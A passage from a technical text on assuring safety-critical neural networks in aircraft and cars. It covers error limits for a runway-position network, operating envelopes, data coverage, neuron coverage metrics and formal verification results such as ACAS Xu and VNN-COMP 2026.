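The controller steers towards the estimated centreline. If the estimate is off by 7.2 metres, the aircraft settles 7.2 metres from the true centreline, and in the worst case the wandering and the drift use up the rest of the margin.

The limit of 7.2 metres is valid only if the assumed 2 degrees and 3 seconds hold, so the developers must make them requirements too. AMLAS likewise asks engineers to make such assumptions explicit, either in the description of the environment or as additional safety requirements. With a heading error of 3 degrees instead of 2, the limit would fall to about 4.1 metres. With the original assumptions but a runway 30 metres wide, it would be −0.3 metres, so no network, however accurate, could meet the criterion with this aircraft and controller. The requirement should therefore include a minimum runway width.

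Adding up the worst-case errors assumes that they all occur at once and in the same direction. This is cautious, and the designers could justify a larger limit by showing that the errors rarely coincide, but that would be a claim about probability, which needs different evidence.

Engineers should check the error limit before testing a network against it. AMLAS suggests reviews by domain experts and simulation of a system that meets the requirements. For the runway, engineers could feed the simulated controller the true position plus an error of just under 7.2 metres and see whether the aircraft stays on the pavement. If it doesn't, they have missed something in the error budget.

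*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how simulation was used to find which component caused a system's failures. The system was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing design whose network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a limit that applies to the network and controller together. The researchers also ran simulations in which the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres in 10 seconds, then stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. In more than 4,000 of these runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent it left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading given to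 the controller, the aircraft always met the requirement, which showed that the network had caused all the failures.

Engineers can also check the aircraft's behaviour directly, without setting an error limit for the network. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for the same taxiing task. It checks whether the aircraft always stays on the runway and whether the controller guides it towards the centre. This avoids combining worst-case assumptions, but the result depends on that controller and model of the aircraft. With an error limit, the network's developers have a criterion they can test on their own.

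### Why average accuracy does not show that the limit holds

The runway network's results are mean squared errors, which cannot show that every error is below 7.2 metres. Suppose, to simplify, that the night figure of 15.74 consisted entirely of squared position errors in metres. Simple arithmetic then gives a ceiling on the share of images that break a limit L:

share of errors of at least L ≤ (mean squared error) / L²

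For a limit of 7.2 metres, the ceiling is 15.74/51.84, or about 30 per cent. Anywhere from none to nearly a third of the night images could therefore break the limit without changing the average. To lower the ceiling to one image in a billion, the developers would need a typical error of about a quarter of a millimetre.

Random simulated runs can also understate how far a network can go wrong. Julian and colleagues tested their taxiing network in 400 random runs under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.287 metres from the centreline, and the largest deviation was 1.015 metres. They then searched for the small image disturbances that would do the most damage. When each pixel could change by up to 2.8 per cent of the brightness range, a sequence of 26 disturbed images took the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline. Such disturbances are far from typical,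 and random ones never took it beyond 5 metres, even at 3.5 per cent. The search is therefore little evidence of how often the network would fail in service, but it shows that the largest deviation in the 400 runs was not an upper limit.

Developers who test a network against the limit therefore have to count the errors that exceed it and report them separately for each condition. A good average over the whole day would have hidden that TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning.

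### How long an error lasts

An aircraft takes time to move sideways. If the controller never turns it more than 2 degrees away from the runway's direction, it moves sideways at no more than 2.1 metres per second when travelling at 60 metres per second. A very large estimation error that lasts a tenth of a second therefore shifts the aircraft by at most about 20 centimetres. Moving 7.2 metres sideways would take about 3.4 seconds, and the controller needs some of that time to turn back. An error of 8 metres that persists for the whole landing roll, however, can put a wheel on the grass. A sensible criterion might therefore permit larger errors for a fraction of a second and apply the 7.2-metre limit to errors that last longer.

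In the study by Paul and colleagues, the requirement on the flight management system sets a duration of ten cycles, but it doesn't define how far apart the estimates must be to "disagree" or how long a cycle lasts. At the dataset's rate of one image per second, ten cycles would take 10 seconds, long enough for an aircraft pointing 2 degrees off to drift 21 metres, which is more than the 17.5 metres available.

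In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how long an automated car approaching a stationary one would have to misperceive it before a crash could result. They describe the danger as a scenario combined with a pattern of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. In the worst case, the car is travelling at 40 km/h, stops braking 19.65 metres from the obstacle and accelerates. Interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds is then enough to cause a collision, which amounts to five frames for a detector that processes ten per second. The tracking software drops a car only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector must miss the obstacle in at least 14 consecutive frames before the car is in danger.

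This makes the requirement on the network much easier to meet. On test frames from everyday traffic, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2 per cent of the time, which Salay and colleagues raised to 6.7 per cent to allow for sampling error. At that rate, if each miss is independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach is about 1 in 87,000. They had only 67 test frames of crowded scenes, so they had to assume an 11 per cent miss rate there, which raised the chance to about 1 in 490. After allowing for how often each condition occurs and how often a car meets such an obstacle, they obtained a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame for this scenario. At ten frames per second, that is roughly one crash in 126 hours of driving, although the estimate is deliberately pessimistic.

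The calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, which the team acknowledges is its weak point. If a car has an unusual shape, the detector may miss it in one frame and in all the frames that follow. In the extreme case, where the detector sees a given car either always or never, the chance of a dangerous run of misses is 6.7 per cent, nearly 6,000 times the calculated value. Testers using a duration requirement therefore need to examine sequences of images, because separate photographs do not show whether misses occur in consecutive frames.

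### When nobody can define what the network should recognise

Critics object that no hazard analysis can produce a complete requirement for a network that has to recognise things instead of estimating a distance. "The car shall stop for a pedestrian" doesn't specify whether the car should stop for a person in a wheelchair, a child behind a parked van or a figure on a poster. AMLAS acknowledges a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the explicit requirements they can write down, and says that even a credible set of requirements for an open environment is very hard to formalise. Runway requirements have the same problem in edge cases. Where two runways cross, or snow covers the paint, it may be unclear which line the network should follow, but the network will output a position anyway.

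Hazard analysis weakens this objection, because developers need to specify only the distinctions that affect safety. Salay and colleagues disregard mistakes that are harmless in the scenario, such as failing to notice a distant car. A braking system doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist if it should stop for both, though it still has to tell either of them from a shadow.

One reply is to limit the size of the error without defining the concept. AMLAS gives the example that any box a network draws around a pedestrian should be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box containing the whole person. It also gives the example of a position within 5 pixels of the true one. Testers can check such requirements against labelled images. Read literally, however, the first also accepts a box that is too small or in the wrong place, and it doesn't apply when the network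 draws no box. The second allows an error ten times as large in centimetres at 100 metres as at 10 metres. The pedestrian study that Salay and colleagues cite sets a limit of 50 centimetres, which is closer to the hazard because it is a physical distance. All of these requirements depend on someone having already decided which objects in the test images are pedestrians.

Developers can also list the conditions in which the network must work. They might require it to identify a person in any pose and under a defined range of lighting. Salay and colleagues suggest making this list more systematic with CV-HAZOP, a version of the guide-word method for computer vision, in which analysts model how a vision system processes a scene and look for ways to disturb each part. The list is still limited by what the analysts know. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet made errors on clear afternoons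 because the aircraft's own shadow was in the image. They confirmed the cause by switching off shadows in the simulator. They also found that conditions interact. Dark cloud worsened the network's performance at 8 a.m. but improved it at 2 p.m., which a team could have missed by testing cloud and time of day separately.

A third approach uses human performance as the standard. For cancer screening, AMLAS proposes that the permitted rates of missed and false diagnoses take account of what human experts achieve on the same task and how closely a clinician checks the result. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) applies this idea to reliability requirements for machine vision. This approach avoids the need to define objects such as pedestrians, because experimenters can show people and the network the same degraded images and compare the results.

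But they still have to choose the people and decide how long each person may look. A network can also match the human error rate while making different errors, such as missing a pedestrian whom no driver would overlook. And a driver who can't see the road clearly slows down, which comparing single images does not capture. Society has so far left such judgements to drivers and doctors, who are accountable for them. AMLAS points out that when a network takes over, domain experts and developers have to settle them at the design stage.

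## Specifying the operating envelope and showing that it is covered

An error limit such as the runway network's 7.2 metres means little until the developers state the conditions in which it must hold. Those conditions form the operating envelope, which determines what data the developers must collect and which failures count against the network. If the envelope is too wide, the developers promise performance they have not tested, but a very narrow one makes the network of little use because the crew must switch it off whenever the weather falls outside the envelope.

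### Writing the envelope down

EASA asks for two operating envelopes, an "operational domain" for the whole system and an "operational design domain" (ODD) for only the network and the processing directly around it. Carmakers use ODD for the whole system, so the abbreviation can mean either envelope. EASA wants applicants to trace the parameters of the network's envelope to those of the system's envelope but does not prescribe a method.

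Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* and try it on PyCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. PyCASX imitates ACAS X, which looks up its advice in precalculated tables. These tables are too large to store easily on certified avionics, so PyCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One component gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice, each with its own operating envelope.

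The envelope is a table. Each row names an attribute, marks it as included or excluded, and gives its range and unit. For the networks, two more columns record how the values are distributed and which sensor supplies them. These are some of the entries:

| Attribute | Whole system | Vertical component | Horizontal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight rules | Instrument or visual | Same | Same |
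| Adverse weather | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference between the two aircraft, up to 10,000 ft either way | Not listed |
| Vertical rate | Up to 5,000 ft/min either way | Same | Not listed |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Not listed | Same |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Not listed | Not listed | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 60 s |
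| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 s | 0 s |
| GPS error | Not listed | None | None |

The team derived the other columns from the first by keeping the attributes that matter to each component's task and translating them into quantities the network uses. The vertical component needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. The range of that difference follows from the other rows, because if each aircraft moves vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. The horizontal distance fits the same reasoning. If each aircraft flies head-on toward the other at 600 knots, they close 20 nautical miles, or about 121,500 feet, in a minute.

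The team then added the characteristics of the sensors and drew a diagram of everything involved in an encounter, which led them to add the pilot's reaction time. They also searched an existing dataset for attributes they had missed, but found none. The last step of the method is a check of the result by independent experts.

The network's envelope therefore starts out narrower than the system's, but it need not stay narrower. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, developers may train a network on a wider range than the system will meet in order to make its performance more stable.

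Two of the entries are hard to defend for a real aircraft. The team took the reaction time of zero from earlier research and set the GPS error to zero because large errors are rare at altitude. Taken literally, a reaction time of zero excludes every flight with a human pilot from the envelope. At the maximum vertical rates, the aircraft close another 167 feet for each second the pilot takes to react, so advice that assumes an instant response may come too late.

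### Ranges that depend on one another

A list of separate ranges can include combinations of values that cannot occur. The horizontal component's envelope includes airspeeds up to 600 knots and requires an aircraft able to turn by at least 3 degrees per second. Turning at that rate at 600 knots takes a sideways acceleration of about 1.65 g, but the envelope limits horizontal acceleration to 1.5 g. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express how one range depends on another, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules, so it records the union of all the ranges. The format also cannot describe how conditions change over time.

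Distributions have the same difficulty. Suppose a fifth of all taxiing is at night and a fifth is on wet pavement. If the two are independent, 4 per cent is on wet pavement at night. If the pavement is wet only at night, the share is 20 per cent, and if it is wet only by day, the share is zero. Developers need the joint distribution, which gives how often each combination occurs, to know how many photographs of wet nights to collect.

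In the PyCASX tables, the distribution column is filled in only for attributes with a single permitted value. The team intends to complete the rest after data collection. But a distribution copied from the data will always match the data, so it cannot reveal that they are unbalanced. Using an independent source, such as records of past flights, would avoid this problem. The distribution also matters after approval, because test results carry over to service only if the aircraft meets conditions in similar proportions. A monitor can use the distribution to detect when those proportions change.

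Werner and colleagues compare their horizontal envelope with one for a related system from MLEAP, a research project that Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis carried out for EASA. The MLEAP envelope has only six parameters, each with a range. It does not specify the type of aircraft, so a conforming dataset could include helicopters. It also lacks the distributions that EASA requires, although the PyCASX envelope is not much better in this respect.

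The MLEAP project listed speeds of up to 1,200 without units. Werner and colleagues' caption gives them in feet per minute, which would limit the aircraft to about 12 knots. The project must have meant feet per second, which makes the limit roughly 711 knots.

### Completeness and representativeness

Once developers have defined the envelope, they can check whether their data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they include examples from every region of the envelope, and representative if the regions appear in the same proportions as in operation. A dataset with ten night photographs among 10,000 includes the night region, but badly under-represents it for an airport where a fifth of the taxiing happens after dark. If developers instead photograph 10,000 taxiing aircraft at random, the proportions will be about right, but a condition that affects one aircraft in 10,000 has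 a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all.

The two aims conflict, because collecting extra examples of rare conditions distorts the proportions. In testing, developers can correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose half the test photographs show night, but only 5 per cent of taxiing happens then. If the network exceeds its error limit on 1 per cent of day photographs and 9 per cent of night ones, the raw failure rate is 5 per cent. The expected rate in service is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9, or 1.4 per cent. Developers should also report the 9 per cent, because that is the rate for anyone taxiing at night.

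EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) lists completeness and representativeness among the main challenges for machine learning in aviation, and MLEAP looked for ways to measure them. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties. These factors concern the technical requirements that shape the envelope, the development process, or aspects of data quality. The team selected the methods it considered applicable from more than 80 publications and tools, then tried them on small practice datasets, on larger familiar ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

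The methods gave some information about tables of numbers and images, but nothing helpful about speech, which the team had converted into lists of numbers. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors, partly because most had been designed for other purposes. "All methods thus remain fuzzy", the team writes, and experts have to interpret the results. A developer who gets a poor score may therefore be unable to tell whether a region lacks data or the data have some other defect. The team also tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task, but neither clearly improved how the network generalised.

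Galibert and colleagues still call the results encouraging and recommend two steps. Before collecting data, developers use the envelope to specify what data they need. After training, they look for conditions in which the network performs badly and adjust the data for those conditions. The second step can reveal a condition that nobody thought to list, but only if the test data contain examples of it.

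### Counting combinations of conditions

Completeness depends on what counts as a region. Suppose the developers of the taxiway network describe its envelope with ten parameters, such as the height of the sun, the cloud cover and the wetness of the paint, and divide each into five levels. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At one photograph per second, it would take 113 days to photograph each combination once, even if the weather cooperated.

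A cheaper target is pairwise coverage, under which every pair of values from two different parameters must appear in at least one test. Ten parameters form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which gives

45 × 25 = 1,125

One test covers 45 of these pairs of values, because it fixes a value for all ten parameters. At least 1,125/45 = 25 tests are needed. Exactly 25 would suffice only if no pair were repeated, which is possible for at most six parameters with five values each, so ten parameters require somewhat more tests. Choosing tests at random is much less efficient, since after 172 tests one pair would still be missing on average.

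Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that any particular combination of three values appears. There are 120 × 125 = 15,000 such combinations, and 25 tests can cover at most 3,000 of them. The aircraft's own shadow caused TaxiNet to make errors on clear afternoons. On a taxiway running in another direction, the shadow might fall outside the camera's view. The fault would then depend on cloud, time of day and direction together, and a test plan could cover all 1,125 pairs without including the combination that triggers it.

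Levels can also be too coarse. If "low sun" means 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon, a test at 12 degrees covers the level but reveals little about glare at 2 degrees. The count also omits any parameter that nobody listed, such as the shadow before its discovery. One test per pair is weaker evidence for a network than for conventional software. A software fault triggered by two settings will usually appear whenever they coincide, whereas a network may process one photograph of a wet taxiway at dusk correctly and fail on the next.

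For images, developers have to count conditions in the scene because there are too many possible inputs to count individually. The runway network uses images of only 8 by 16 grey pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has 309 digits. Pairwise coverage reduces the target to about 533 million pairs of pixel values, but those pairs have no useful meaning. Developers could cover them all with random noise, without ever showing the network a runway. Real photographs would never cover them all, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar shades and many of the pairs don't occur. Developers who count conditions still have to accept that each combination stands for a vast number of different images.

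### Coverage inside the network

Since developers cannot try every input, they might check how thoroughly the tests have exercised the network. Testers of conventional software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If a program has a separate branch for wet paint and no test runs it, the coverage measurement shows that the branch is untested.

A network's program has no such branch. It multiplies, adds and applies the activation function in the same order for every photograph, and only the numbers differ. The ReLU treats positive and negative sums differently, but a single photograph will normally produce both somewhere among the nodes, so one test can run every line and take every branch. Bezzecchi and colleagues say these measures lose their power to discriminate because every input exercises all the nodes to some degree.

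Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting nodes instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of nodes that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = (nodes whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test) / (all nodes)

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's nodes that a set of tests activates, rises gradually as testers add inputs, unlike code coverage. For three networks that read handwritten digits, the full standard test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the nodes. A tool introduced with this measure takes several networks trained for the same task and alters images until the networks disagree, while also aiming to activate nodes that earlier tests left inactive. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so the tool needs no labels for the altered images.

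Other researchers soon proposed stricter measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced criteria defined over pairs of nodes.

| Measure | What the tests must achieve |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activate every node above the threshold at least once |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k sections of every node's output range in training |
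| Boundary coverage | Push every node above and below that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push every node above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make every node one of the k most active in its layer at least once |
| Sign-Sign coverage | Show that a change of sign in one node can by itself change the sign of a node in the next layer |

High boundary coverage is not obviously desirable, because inputs that push nodes beyond their range in training are likely to be unusual. Some may lie outside the operating envelope, where the network doesn't have to work.

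Tests can also reach full neuron coverage and still miss a plain error. Suppose engineers want a network that outputs the absolute value of a number x, capped at 3. They build one with two ReLU nodes, one active for positive x and the other for negative x, and add the two outputs. Tests with 1 and −1 give the right answers and activate both nodes, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent. But for x = 5, the network outputs 5 instead of 3. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports the same weakness in practice, where testers could still find faulty behaviour in unusual cases after reaching 100 per cent coverage.

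### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The counterexample shows that coverage does not guarantee correctness, which is also true of conventional software. Coverage could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage tended to find more faults. Pei and colleagues' tool found many faults, but it searched for disagreements as well as coverage, so the faults do not show that coverage helped.

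Researchers had supported their coverage measures with the adversarial examples they found, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Li and colleagues objected in 2019 that adversarial examples turn up in nearly all the regions into which the measures divide the input space, and *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) makes the same argument. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not coverage rises.

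Later experiments tested more directly whether raising neuron coverage helps to find defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified algorithms that generate adversarial examples so that they also raised neuron coverage. The resulting test sets revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to favour particular answers. Yan and colleagues (2020) found that tools guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than tools that follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the input increases the error fastest.

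These results mostly concern artificial faults. A measure that does badly on images altered by an algorithm might do better on photographs with glare on the lens. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead examines whether networks whose tests reach high coverage are harder to fool. As its title states, the correlation is limited, which is also discouraging for anyone who wants to use coverage as evidence of safety.

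*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) evaluates six measures on image classifiers and on TaxiNet. It cautions that many structural measures respond poorly to how varied the tests are and how many defects they find. It still provides a tool that calculates all six, so that engineers can compare test sets and inspect what happens inside a network. This is a reasonable use, because if a node stays inactive throughout testing, either the tests lack some condition or the network doesn't need the node, and both are worth investigating. Engineers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right, or how many faults remain once every node has been active.

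Experiments have mostly contradicted the analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage, where running more statements makes testers more likely to find a problem, though *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from it. Until someone shows that neuron coverage is linked to faults in ordinary photographs, a safety case should not rest on a neuron coverage score. Counts of the conditions tested within the operating envelope are also crude, but a reviewer can use them to find conditions that nobody tested, such as wet paint at night.

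## Setting and proving output bounds and monotonicity

No matter how many conditions developers test, untested inputs remain between them. For some properties, engineers can cover these inputs with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in a region. Output bounds are the easiest properties to state for such a proof, and engineers can also state monotonicity exactly.

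### What the two properties state

Let f be the function the network computes, and let R be a region of its inputs, such as all inputs with a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second.

- Output bound: for every x in R, f(x) lies in a stated set S.
- Monotonicity in input i: if x and x′ are both in R, differ only in input i, and x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

If the output should fall when the input rises, engineers apply the second definition to −f.

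An output bound follows from a hazard when outputs of a certain size are dangerous in certain conditions. Suppose a network sets the nosewheel angle of a taxiing aircraft with a wheelbase of 12 metres, and the aircraft may skid if its sideways acceleration exceeds 0.2 g. The largest safe angle δ at speed v then satisfies

tan δ = 0.2 × 9.81 × 12 / v²

This gives 13.2 degrees at 10 metres per second but only 3.4 degrees at 20. A single bound for the whole speed range would have to be 3.4 degrees, which is needlessly strict at low speeds. Engineers can instead divide the range into narrow bands and set a limit for each.

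A few lines of conventional code could also clip the angle to the limit, which would make a proof unnecessary. Clipping doesn't help when the network chooses between actions, such as turning left or right, because the code would have to determine which action is correct.

Some hazards require a network's response to be monotonic, meaning that it must never weaken as a given quantity changes in the more dangerous direction. For example, a braking network must not brake less as an obstacle gets closer. Monotonicity also reduces the work needed for other checks. If a network brakes hard enough at 20 metres, and its braking never weakens as the distance shrinks, it brakes hard enough at every shorter distance with the other inputs unchanged.

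### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden nodes:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The requirement is y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method of proof, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one step at a time:

- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the first node's output lies in [0, 1], and twice that lies in [0, 2].
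- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and so does the second node's output.
- The difference y therefore lies in [−2, 2].

This doesn't prove the requirement. The output could reach 2 only if the first node output 1 and the second output 0. The first condition needs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the second needs both inputs to be 0. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible combination because it treats the two nodes as independent.

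Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the problem, because the network is linear within each case. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − 3x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then y = −x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0. The first calculation showed that y never falls below −2. It reaches −2 when both inputs are 1, and it reaches 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The true range is therefore [−2, 1], and the requirement holds.

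Linear relaxation can sometimes avoid the split. If a node's weighted sum z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the first node, l is −1 and u is 1, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The second node's sum is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Together these give

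y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) − (x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 2x₂ ≤ 1

Here x₁ cancels out, which interval arithmetic misses. Relaxation is still an approximation, though, and it fails to prove the harder requirement that y ≤ −0.4 whenever x₂ ≥ 0.5. The table shows the upper bound on y from each method.

| Method | Both inputs from 0 to 1 | x₂ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | −0.17 |
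| Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 1 (exact) | −0.5 (exact) |

The same case split shows whether the network is monotone in each input. As x₂ rises, y always falls, because its slope is −3 in one case and −1 in the other. As x₁ rises, the slope is +1 if x₁ is the larger input and −1 if it is the smaller, so the network is monotone in x₂ but not in x₁. For example, with x₂ fixed at 0.5, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 takes y from −0.5 down to −1 and back up to −0.5.

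Engineers can also turn tests into a proof if they know how steep the function can be. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk on neural networks in aircraft, lists this among the available techniques. Suppose they test the small network on a grid of 25 points, with each input at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the largest output is 1. Every other input pair lies within 0.125 of a grid point in each direction, and y changes by at most 1 per unit of x₁ and 3 per unit of x₂. So y can exceed its value at the nearest grid point by at most 0.125 × (1 + 3) = 0.5, which proves y ≤ 1.5. With five inputs the same grid has 3,125 points, which are still easy to test, but for the 128 pixels of the runway network the number of points has 90 digits.

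### From two nodes to three hundred

In larger networks, only the nodes whose sums can change sign within the region need to be split into two cases. Each of these nodes doubles the total number of cases, so if all 300 nodes of a network can change sign, there are 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Nearly all research on verifying neural networks is about how to avoid checking most of these cases.

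Early work used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of formulas or show that none exist. To verify a bound, an engineer uses the solver to look for a counterexample, an input in R whose output lies outside S. If none exists, the bound holds. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that without its activation functions, a network is a set of linear formulas, which standard algorithms handle easily. Each ReLU adds an either-or condition, and these conditions cause the exponential growth.

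*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver for verifying neural networks. As *DeepSafe* (2017) describes it, the solver handles the weighted sums first and tries to satisfy the ReLU conditions only as needed, which often lets it safely ignore many of them. Reluplex could verify networks about ten times as large as earlier solvers could.

Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 nodes in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the encounter. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One desired property is that the network advises a strong right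 turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Here, R contains those encounters and S contains every set of five scores in which "strong right" is the lowest.

Current tools mostly combine relaxation and splitting in a method called branch and bound. The tool first uses relaxation to calculate a bound for the whole region. If that bound is tight enough to prove the property, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the tool divides the problem in two and calculates a new bound for each half, where the relaxation is tighter. It discards every part it has proved and keeps dividing the rest until nothing is left or it finds a counterexample. It can divide the problem on the sign of a node, as in the hand calculation, or on the range of an input. PyRAT, a French tool, divides inputs when the network is small and nodes when it is large, because halving the range of one pixel among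 thousands does very little to tighten the bound.

### What tools can prove in 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition, VNN-COMP, on standard problems and rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table shows the outcome for the best tool on six of the benchmarks. "Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample.

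| Networks | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with an image generator | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Bearing-life estimators | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| A large image classifier (VGG-16) | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classifiers, including hard cases chosen on purpose | thousands | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

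The ACAS Xu problems once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but splitting still matters. A deliberately simple entry that used relaxation without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. A quarter of the checks ended with a specific encounter in which the network breaks the property, so a finished check does not always mean that the property holds.

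Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the network's size. The winning tool proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. These properties concern small changes to particular photographs, and relatively few nodes may change sign within such a small region. Conversely, in one of the competition's benchmarks, a program rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more nodes that can change sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

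The taxiing controller takes camera images as input but appears in the table with only four inputs. It comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which places a second network in front of the controller. This second network generates the runway view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. A region of positions is easy to specify, whereas nobody can write down the region of pixel values that counts as "a runway seen from 3 metres left of the centreline". The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it does not apply to snow if that network was never trained to generate snow.

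Cofer argued in 2023 that networks could qualify even at DAL A if they have a few well-defined numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values, which excludes image networks. The 2026 results mostly support that distinction between numerical and image inputs. Tools can now prove some properties of image networks, but usually only for inputs close to individual images, which is much weaker than proving a bound over the whole operating envelope.

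### A collision-avoidance network that had already flown

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examines a Boeing network that engineers had already tried in flight with two light aircraft. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes each and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. Its developers had no table of correct answers, so they trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated encounters, penalising it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarding it for returning to its route.

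The team wanted to know whether the network ever lets the distance shrink below 2,000 metres when it could have prevented this. The distance depends on sines and cosines, which Marabou cannot handle, so the team looked for a simpler condition at the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If both fly at speed v, the distance d changes at the rate

rate of change of d = v (cos α − cos φ)

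Here α is the angle between the other aircraft's course and the line joining the two aircraft, and φ is the angle between that line and the controlled aircraft's course after its next turn. For angles between 0 and 180 degrees, the distance shrinks when φ is smaller than α. When the other aircraft is on the right, this happens exactly when the controlled aircraft turns right by more than the difference between the two headings. For example, if the other aircraft's heading is 1 degree further to the right, the network may turn right by at most 1 degree in the next second, and if it is 2 degrees further to the left, the network must turn left by at least 2 degrees. The hazard can therefore be written as a linear limit on the output, which Marabou can check.

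The limit matters only while the headings differ by less than 3 degrees, because beyond that no permitted turn can change the outcome. A check of sampled directions to the other aircraft, between 0 and 180 degrees, found a violation for every one.

They also wrote down the expected behaviour in six typical encounters, and the network violated the expectation in five. According to Cofer's talk, the network always turned away from an aircraft less than 2,750 metres away and flying in the same direction, as it should. But it did not turn away from an approaching aircraft that had already reached the minimum distance. In a separate check of local robustness, a small change in the inputs switched one strong left turn to a right turn.

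Liu and colleagues suspect that the network had little training near the 2,000-metre boundary because the simulated encounters seldom reached it. The proofs do not measure how often violations would occur in service, and an aircraft that comes slightly closer than 2,000 metres is still a long way from a collision. The violations are still real outputs of the network, and the team suggests using them as training examples, since engineers can usually say what the correct turn would have been.

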